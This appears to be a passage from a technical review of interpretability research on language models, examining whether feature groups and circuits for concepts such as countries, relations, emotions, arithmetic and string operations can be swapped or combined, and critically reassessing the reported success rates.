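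The scores did have some use in choosing which heads to remove. Bouchaffra removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores, based on each head's own entropy and its pair scores. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after removing the same number at random. When fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. If the joint entropies in other layers are also near the maximum, a head's score depends mostly on how varied its own attention is, so the ranking could work without measuring any interaction between heads.

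## Can parts of circuits for different concepts be recombined?

To answer "What is the capital of China?", a model has to combine an entity (China) with a relation (capital city). If it represents the two separately, researchers should be able to swap one or both for others and get the answer to a different question. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested this in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The swaps usually worked for facts about countries, less often for translating words, and rarely for changing the form of verbs.

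### Building the groups

Deng and colleagues represent each country or relation by a group of SAE features that are active together. They build the groups in five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three similar sentences about other countries, and record the SAE features at every layer.
2. At each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active at any token.
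3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens has a correlation above 0.9.
4. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because they are too general.
5. Treat each set of linked features as one group.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only the country facts and got about 70 groups from each prompt. Only two or three of these groups had a large effect on the answer when the researchers removed them.

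The researchers chose the groups for each concept by hand, partly based on how removing a group changed the model's output. Without the China group, for example, the model completed the sentence with other countries' capitals, most often Madrid. The features' published labels helped less because none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. But the groups were consistent, and prompts about China's capital and currency produced exactly the same China group.

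Most country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups for country facts were all in the second half of the network.

A correlation over one short prompt is weak evidence that two features belong in the same group. If both are active only on the word "China", they will correlate almost perfectly whatever they represent. The case for these groups therefore depends on what happens when researchers swap them.

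### Single and double swaps

To swap China for Nigeria, the researchers set the features in the China group to zero and raised those in the Nigeria group by a fixed fraction of their maximum recorded activity. They tested the swaps on questions that were worded differently and included no examples. For a question about China's currency, swapping the country made "Naira" the most likely answer. Changing the relation from currency to language made the top answer "Chinese" or "Mandarin", and making both changes produced "English", Nigeria's official language.

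Deng and colleagues report success rates of up to 98% for swapping one part, when changing the target language in translation, and up to 90% for swapping both, when changing country facts. Because these figures come from different tasks, the lower rate doesn't show that the two swaps interfere with each other, even though it is below the 96% (0.98 × 0.98) expected if each swap worked 98% of the time and failures were independent.

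The rates in the table are comparable. The last column multiplies the two single-swap rates, which gives the expected rate for a double swap if the failures are independent.

| Task | Country, word or verb swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

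For country facts, the two swaps failing independently would explain the whole drop. The larger Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result on this task. The single swaps succeeded 93% and 97% of the time, and both together succeeded 92% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if failures were independent.

Double swaps did worse than expected in translation, but not for every language. With French as the target, they worked 69% of the time, against an expected 70%. With Spanish, they worked only 57% of the time, although the single swaps had worked 74% and 100% of the time.

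For verbs, double swaps worked more often than expected, mainly because of questions about a verb's first letter. On those questions, the single swaps worked 57% and 81% of the time. If the two swaps succeeded independently, the double swap would work 46% of the time, but it worked 79% of the time.

These comparisons still mix different steering strengths because the researchers tuned the strengths separately for single and double swaps, choosing those that worked best on the test questions themselves. They also report the success rate at each strength they tried, so we can compare single and double swaps at the same strengths. In the table, the first strength applies to the country, word or verb and the second to the relation.

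| Task | Strengths | First part alone | Relation alone | Both | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.10 and 0.40 | 96% | 93% | 85% | 89% |
| Country facts | 0.15 and 0.45 | 84% | 92% | 90% | 77% |
| Translation | 0.05 and 0.35 | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verbs | 0.05 and 0.70 | 48% | 21% | 19% | 10% |

For country facts, the double swap does slightly worse than expected at the first pair of strengths and much better at the second. One possible reason is that strongly amplifying the country group makes the model name the country instead of, say, its currency, and that amplifying the relation corrects this. We can't tell from the headline figures whether the two parts interfere.

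Even at fixed strengths, the actual and expected rates can differ without any interaction inside the model. If both kinds of swap tend to fail on the same countries or verbs, the double swap's success rate will be higher than the product of the two single-swap success rates.

An interaction contrast has a different problem here. Suppose we ask for China's capital and count how often the model answers "Naira". It answers "Beijing" with no swap, "Abuja" if we swap only the country, and a Chinese currency if we swap only the relation. It answers "Naira" only after both swaps, so the contrast would be close to the double swap's full success rate.

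As in the Austin example, simply adding logits could also produce this result, so testing for cooperation would require measuring the logit of "Naira" in all four conditions.

### What "up to 90%" leaves out

The 90% success rate is the average for the best of three tasks, and success varied a lot within that task. Double swaps to a country's capital always worked, but those to Japan's currency worked only 22% of the time. In translation, double swaps to "love" always worked, while those to "fish" worked 10% of the time.

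The scoring was also fairly lenient, because an answer of up to five tokens usually counted if it contained the right word anywhere. When the researchers swapped China's language for Nigeria's capital, the model's most likely first word was "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city. The full answer also named Abuja, the capital, so it counted as a success.

Some of the failures suggest that removing a group leaves part of the original concept behind. After the researchers replaced "fish" with another word, the model often gave words for the sea, rivers or boats. For example, replacing "fish" with "here" in Spanish and German produced the words for "sea". In another case, the original task was to give the antonym of "break", and the swap should have produced "Include". The model wrote "Exclude", so it had applied both the old relation (antonym) and the new one (capitalization).

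Swapping whole groups of features worked more often than swapping only the most influential feature for each country or relation. The two single swaps worked 96% and 93% of the time with full groups, compared with 83% each with only the top feature. The double swap worked 90% of the time with full groups, compared with 75% with only the top features.

For verbs, double swaps to a synonym, an antonym or a past tense almost never worked, and many of the outputs were nonsense. The verb groups were also less specific. Removing them cut accuracy from 100% to 73% on country facts and to 64% on translation. Deng and colleagues suggest that these relations are hard to capture with features that promote particular words, since almost any word can be a synonym or antonym of another. Attention heads may represent them better.

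### Swapping parts of a traced circuit

Lindsey and colleagues swapped antonyms in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the answer on a single prompt.

To test the middle step of the chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for another place, recorded on a similar prompt. The model answered Sacramento when given the features for California, and Atlanta when given those for Georgia. The swap also worked with places that aren't American states, producing Victoria for British Columbia and Beijing for China, but some of these features had to be activated more strongly. The part of the circuit that finds a capital can therefore take other places as input, though it seems to work most easily with states.

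In another experiment, the model completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers identified three parts of the circuit: the operation (finding an antonym), the word (small) and the language. They swapped each part separately:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features made the model give a synonym of "small".
- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it answer "cold".
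- Replacing the language features made it give the antonym of "small" in the new language.

After the first two swaps, the model still answered in the language of the prompt. This suggests that it uses much of the same circuitry for antonyms in all three languages and determines the output language separately.

These experiments changed one part at a time, so they don't show how well two swaps combine. They also don't give a success rate comparable to those for Gemma, because the researchers studied only a few prompts in detail, all from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method worked.

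### Vectors for a task without its language

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar separation of task and language in attention heads. They studied seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples of the relation and then a new word to apply it to. The prompts were open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English.

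The researchers built two kinds of vector, each by summing the outputs of a few attention heads. A function vector uses the heads that matter most to the task. To find them, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, restored each head's normal output in turn, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A concept vector uses the heads whose outputs are most similar when two prompts share a relation, whatever the prompts' format.

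The top five heads selected by the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 had at most four in common. Function vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions about the same relation, so function vectors represent the question format as well as the relation.

To see how each kind of vector steers the model, the researchers mixed two tasks in one prompt. It had three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French, and then a new word. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

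| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector made the English antonym more likely every time, while the function vector also carried over the language or format of its source. This is only one example, but concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats in all four models.

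In another test, the antonym examples were in Spanish and the competing task was translating Spanish into English. The concept vector, taken from English antonym questions, still made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym. Much as in the Haiku experiment, the model combined the relation from the vector with the language of the prompt.

However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt gave no examples of the relation. They can strengthen a task that is already present but don't seem able to start one. When the source and the prompt had the same format, function vectors usually had the larger effect. The heads that represent a relation most generally are therefore not the ones that most affect the model's output.

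Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads may recognise the task and pass it to the function heads, or they may belong to a separate backup circuit. Removing each set alone and then both together would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't test how the two sets interact.

### Separate and shared parts of emotion circuits

Circuits for related concepts may share some parts. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits of six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They had the model respond in each emotion to descriptions of everyday events, and found the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion's direction.

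The circuits for different emotions overlapped little in their neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in their attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that each emotion has its own neurons and that shared heads carry emotional information between tokens.

Part of the overlap in attention heads, and perhaps most of it, could be due to chance. This model has only 24 heads per layer, and the circuits contain an average of ten units for each attention or feed-forward block. Two circuits that each used ten randomly chosen heads per layer would share about 42% of their heads, or about 26% if we divide the shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two circuits combined. Chance would produce almost no overlap between the neurons, because each layer has about 8,000 of them.

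When the researchers steered replies towards an emotion by shifting the activity of a circuit's units, the replies matched that emotion in 99.65% of cases, according to GPT-4o-mini, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering. The gain was largest for surprise, where the success rate rose from 67.71% to 100%.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a split by depth, not by type of unit. They studied how Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images and text, describes the emotion in a picture. They paired emotional images with versions edited to look neutral, then copied the output of individual attention heads from the model's run on the emotional image into its run on the neutral one. This showed which heads moved the model's activations towards each emotion's direction.

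In the middle layers, where the model gathers emotional cues from the image, few heads worked for all four emotions tested, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. In the later layers, where the model writes its description, many of the same heads worked for every emotion. The neurons also differed by depth. For anger, earlier neurons responded to causes such as "killing" and later ones to the emotion itself.

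This arrangement suggests that two emotions, such as anger and happiness, might interfere while the model writes, because they could depend on the same heads then even if they use mostly separate parts while it reads the image. A head has a limited amount of attention to divide among tokens, so attending more to evidence of one emotion could leave less for the other.

The main experiments in both papers don't test this because they target one emotion at a time. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the heads and neurons for all four emotions together, which raised the average score on nine emotion-recognition datasets from 58.1% to 64.8%. But this multiplies the activity the image has already caused, so it makes an existing emotion easier to recognise and doesn't blend two emotions.

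Testing a blend such as happiness and sadness would take the usual four conditions, with a separate score for each emotion. The vectors from Wang and colleagues would complicate the result because the researchers subtract the average of all six emotions from each one, which makes the six vectors add up to roughly zero. If six vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −0.2. Adding two complete vectors would therefore usually weaken both, even if the model could easily combine the emotions. This effect should be smaller when the researchers change only the neurons in each circuit, because the circuits share so few.

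### A model trained to have separable concepts

Another approach is to train a model so that researchers can add and remove its concepts directly. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with an extra concept layer just before the output. An automatic system labeled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, and the layer learned to represent these concepts during training. The layer also represents concepts that the model discovers by itself, and a remainder that neither kind of concept captures.

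The logit of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. Changing two concepts in this layer should therefore change the logits by the sum of the two separate changes, making the interaction contrast zero at that step. This additivity follows from the design, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are independent. The concepts still compete for probability, and each chosen token affects what the model writes next.

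Putting the concept layer at the end also limits what a swap can do. Replacing Texas with California worked in Haiku because later parts of the network could find California's capital. In Steerling-8B, only the output step comes after the concept layer, so adding a concept can promote words associated with it but can't make the model recall a related fact in the same step.

Guide Labs says that users can strengthen or suppress concepts without retraining the model. It also reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Both claims come from the model's developer. Even when the concepts' contributions add exactly in the logits, the resulting text may not express both concepts well.

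## Is the circuit for a compound task the union of the circuits for its parts?

To work out (61 − 45) × 45, a model can subtract and then multiply. Suppose researchers have found one circuit for subtraction and another for multiplication. According to the union hypothesis, pooling their parts gives the circuit for the compound task:

circuit(A then B) = circuit(A) ∪ circuit(B)

If the circuit for a compound task were generally the union of the circuits for its parts, a few circuits would explain many compound tasks. For example, ten operations form 100 ordered pairs. The swaps of countries and relations in Gemma showed that parts can be exchanged while the rest of the network keeps running. The union hypothesis is a stronger claim because it requires the combined parts to perform the compound task without the rest of the network.

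We can test the hypothesis in three ways. In an overlap test, we find a circuit for the compound task directly and compare its components with the union's. In a performance test, we run the union circuit alone, with everything outside it removed or held at a neutral value, and score it on the compound task. In a mechanism test, we check whether the union gets its answers by the same steps as the full model.

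A union can pass one of these tests and fail another. It could contain 99% of the right parts but lack the one connection that carries the 16 from the subtraction to the multiplication. Or it could give the right answers through a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

### Combining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, made the first systematic attempt at a performance test. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of the operations take a single string:

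| Operation | Output for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they trained a mask that marks which neuron outputs to keep. The training favoured small masks that left the model's answers unchanged. They set every output outside the mask to its average over prompts for that operation. The union of two circuits keeps every output that either mask keeps.

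The table shows how often some of the unions, and the circuits they came from, gave exactly the right string.

| Union | Scored on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
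| Shift and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 46% |

The first row is the most striking result, because neither circuit can echo by itself. If an empty circuit scores zero, the interaction contrast is +72 percentage points. But the contrast in the fourth row is −86 points, because adding the repeat circuit to the swap circuit gives a network that can't repeat at all.

The repeat circuit copies the string and then starts again, and the reverse circuit starts from the last symbol. Together, they might produce an echo by copying the string once and then starting again from the last symbol. This would write the extra D, but the network would also have to stop there. Mondorf and colleagues suggest more generally that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards a state from which the model can echo. They didn't trace the steps, so the mechanism test remains open.

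Echo also isn't the compound of repeat and reverse, because repeating A B C D and then reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A. The 78% therefore shows that a union can do something its parts can't, but it doesn't show that the circuit for a compound task is a union. A direct test would give the union a nested instruction such as "reverse repeat A B C D". The full model was trained on nested instructions, so it should be able to follow them.

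The full model echoes correctly 99.9% of the time, so restoring enough of the network will bring that ability back, whichever parts researchers restore. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit instead would show how much of the 78% depends on the reverse circuit in particular.

A simpler reason for doubt is that the copy circuit can't repeat a string, even though repeating a string amounts to copying it twice. The repeat circuit, however, copies well. Repeating also requires a mechanism to start the second copy, which a circuit found on single copies need not include.

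### Why the order of the two circuits matters

The order of the circuits in these unions matters, because neurons outside both masks take their average values from the first circuit's operation. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on every repeat prompt and 0 on every reverse prompt, so it indicates which operation to perform. Replacing its activity with the average for an operation changes nothing within that operation, so the search for a small circuit drops the neuron from both masks. It is then fixed at 4 in the union of repeat and reverse but at 0 in the union of reverse and repeat, so the two networks behave differently even though their masks are identical.

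Some of the failures fit this explanation. When swap came first and repeat second, accuracy on swap fell only from 94% to 84%, while accuracy on repeat fell to zero. When reverse came first and echo second, reverse fell from 96% to 80% and echo from 93% to 6%. The pair of shift and echo fits less well, since each task lost about half its accuracy. Running the same pairs in the opposite order would show how much the replacement values contribute.

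Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes the asymmetry. But the circuits Mondorf and colleagues found this way were less faithful to the model, and their neurons differed noticeably from those in the circuits found with averages.

Gentler replacement values can carry information about the task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured this in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. Replacement activations from another prompt had an average cosine of 0.996 with the originals. An earlier method had used such replacements to find a circuit. When everything outside that circuit was zeroed, it chose the right name only 51.6% of the time, about as often as guessing. A union that passes a performance test with gentle replacements may therefore depend partly on components outside it. Zeroing is stricter, but it can put the model in states it never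 normally reaches, so a failure is also hard to interpret.

### Two-step arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used gradients to score every connection and identify one circuit for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and division, and one for two-step problems like (61 − 45) × 45. They then measured the overlap between two circuits by counting how many of the highest-scoring connections they shared.

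| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and compound | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union overlaps with the compound circuit more than the single circuits overlap with each other, but only by about a third more than the closer control. More than half of the compound circuit's top 1,000 connections are missing from the union's top 1,000. Some of the missing connections may pass the result of the first step to the second.

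The controls are also easy to beat, because they compare single circuits with each other, while a union draws on two circuits and so has more chances to match the compound circuit. The multiplication circuit alone might share 65 of the top 100 connections with the compound circuit, in which case adding the subtraction circuit would contribute little. Better controls would compare the compound circuit with each part separately, and with the union of one relevant and one irrelevant circuit.

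Results from larger models suggest that overlap is weak evidence that a compound task's circuit is the union of the circuits for its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for the other. The union and the compound task's circuit could therefore overlap heavily just because both contain components that the model uses for almost every task.

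Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, so it is hard to say which neurons a union should include.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the union is useful for fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Their version uses larger matrices in five layers. They chose these layers either at random or by finding where the connections in the compound circuit, or in the union, changed most during an earlier round of fine-tuning.

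| Method | Share of parameters trained | Accuracy on two-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary LoRA, medium | 0.88% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, large | 1.75% | 64.7% |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 62.3% |
| Five layers chosen with the union | 0.72% | 65.5% |
| Five layers chosen with the compound circuit | 0.72% | 67.2% |

Using the union to choose layers gave about two-thirds as much improvement over random layers as using the compound circuit did. This is useful because researchers then don't have to find a new circuit for every compound task. But this is an easy test, since the union only has to indicate five suitable layers, and it could do that even if many of its connections within those layers were wrong.

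Wang and colleagues conclude that combined circuits can effectively represent the circuit for the compound task. Their evidence is too indirect to support this conclusion, because they didn't run the combined circuits by themselves on the two-step problems.

### Syllables from phoneme circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined many more circuits. They found 39 in the speech model HuBERT, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, and each detects whether its sound is present in a recording. They then used the circuits to transcribe syllables made of one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

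The plain union did substantially worse than running the two circuits separately, even for pairs of vowels. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. First, some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit dominates the union. Second, a connection that one circuit needs can harm another.

The method deals with the first problem by rescaling the masks. If one circuit keeps 2% of the weights in some part of the network and another keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the method multiplies the first circuit's mask by 3 and the second's by one-third. To limit interference, it pools the masks one set of weights or connections at a time, and keeps each pooled mask only if every circuit's F1 stays within 0.02 of what that circuit scores on its own.

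The order of merging also mattered. The system identified 82.3% of the vowels with the circuits run separately, 77.9% when they were added one at a time to a growing group, and 81.8% when they were merged in pairs, then in fours and so on. The full HuBERT model scored 86.4%. The pairwise method stores the results in a tree, so two vowels can keep sharing a mask even if a third vowel later proves incompatible with it.

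On syllables, the merged circuits scored 64.8%, nearly as high as the separate circuits' 66.0%. Guessing would be right about once in 720 tries if all combinations were equally likely. The comparison doesn't include a score for the full HuBERT model on syllables, so we can't tell how much accuracy the system lost before merging.

As Wei and colleagues say, none of the 39 circuits can transcribe syllables alone, but the separate circuits can already do it as a group, before the researchers merge any of them. This ability comes from steps outside the network. Another circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system then puts the most likely consonant and the most likely vowel in that order. No vowel circuit uses the output of a consonant circuit. If the errors are independent, 82.3% accuracy on vowels and about 80% on consonants and order together would be enough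 to give 66% accuracy on syllables.

The merging of detectors happens inside the network, but it is only partial. At least some circuits share a mask for 99.5% of the sets of weights and connections, but all of them share one for only 30.3%, so the system still needs different versions of the network for different sounds. The result is good evidence that circuits can share most of their parts with little loss in performance, if researchers check each merge. It is also evidence against simply taking the union of the circuits, but it doesn't test a compound task in which one part depends on another.

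An earlier result for GPT-2 was more favourable to the plain union. According to Wei and colleagues, a 2025 version of the study by Yu and colleagues found that the union of two circuits largely preserved performance on the two original tasks. This is again an easier test than performing a compound task.

### What connects the parts

For the prompt "16 × 45 =", the multiplication circuit can get the 16 from the input. In (61 − 45) × 45, the 16 exists only in the model's activations, so the subtraction circuit has to pass it to the multiplication circuit. There is no reason to expect circuits found on simple subtraction and multiplication prompts to include that connection.

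Whether the union contains this connection depends on how researchers define circuits. If a circuit is a set of connections, the union leaves out any connection that neither part needed. If it is a set of neurons, as in the string experiments, the union keeps all the connections between its neurons, including those between the two parts.

Depth can also be a problem, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If subtraction finishes at layer 15 and multiplication starts at layer 8, the multiplication circuit can't use the result of the subtraction while the model processes the same token. The model would need another copy of the multiplication circuit in later layers, or a different method.

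A union of circuits also doesn't specify the order of the operations. Reversing A B C D and then shifting it gives C B A D, while shifting first gives A D C B, yet the union hypothesis assigns the same circuit to both tasks. One circuit could perform both if it read the order from the prompt, but the parts that do this needn't belong to the circuit for either single operation. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that recognising a composition and matching each skill to the right step are crucial to success. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that a model can perform each single step perfectly and still fail the whole task, because the later steps can occur in contexts that are rare when the model learns each step separately.

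Components that both circuits share can also cause problems, because the two tasks may need the same attention head to attend to different tokens or send different information. GPT-2's inhibition heads, for example, help it with the Mary and John task but slightly hinder it in naming an object's colour. A compound of the two tasks could need these heads to be both active and inactive.

### Several equally good circuits

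A task can have many circuits, whereas the hypothesis assumes one for each part. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the Mary and John task when everything else is set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

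Twenty searches without the penalty also produced very different circuits. The circuits had an average accuracy of 99.95%, but only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

If each of two parts has 20 good circuits, researchers can form 400 unions. Some might perform the compound task and others might not, so testing one union is weak evidence about the rest. The compound task may also have several good circuits, so before measuring how much a union overlaps with one of them, researchers need to know how much those circuits overlap with each other. If two searches for the compound circuit find circuits that share only 4% of their connections, we can't expect a union to share more than that with either one.

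Fewer circuits qualify when the definition of success is stricter. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Mondorf and colleagues, who also required circuits to match the full model's probabilities, got the same mask from five searches for one operation. But their searches gave every neuron the same starting value, so this result shows that the search is stable and doesn't rule out other circuits.

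Chen and colleagues also found a case that counts against the union hypothesis, though they don't present it that way. Their search found no circuit with above 80% accuracy that lacked three particular connections. They then divided the prompts into two groups by whether the recipient's name came first or second, and for each group they found good circuits without the three connections. If the union of two such circuits worked on both groups, it would be the kind of circuit that the first search failed to find. Either these unions don't work, or the search missed them, perhaps because it favours small circuits.

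### Does the model work through the parts?

The same three connections show why a correct answer isn't enough for the mechanism test. They run from the input through the first feed-forward block and head 10.7 to the output, and by themselves they produce the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words, so this small circuit may favour "Mary" mainly because "John" appears twice and the head suppresses it more. The full model also uses the name movers, which the small circuit leaves out.

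The full model may also do a compound task without doing its parts separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied questions that need two facts, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In some cases they found the intermediate answer in the model's activations on the way to the final answer. In others they did not detect it, and the model seemed to go directly from the question to the answer. The direct route dominated when a simple shift in the model's word vectors led from the starting word to the final answer.

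If a model answers directly, a union of the two single-fact circuits might still give the right answer, but not in the way the model does. Khandelwal and Pavlick also confirmed that models can know both facts and still fail to combine them, so having the circuits for both parts isn't enough to do the compound task.

A single compound task may include questions of both kinds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that standard searches return one circuit per task, even if the model handles individual examples differently. A search over mixed questions would blend the two routes, and we would learn little about either route by comparing that blend with a union. The answer may also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters and found that the heads behind the Mary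 and John task differ between models, as does the type of attention pattern that carries the effect.

In the arithmetic example, researchers could test the mechanism by changing the intermediate result. They would find where the full model represents 16, change it to 17 and check whether the answer moves from 720 to 765. They would then make the same change in the union circuit. If the answer changes in the full model but not in the union, the union computes the answer some other way.
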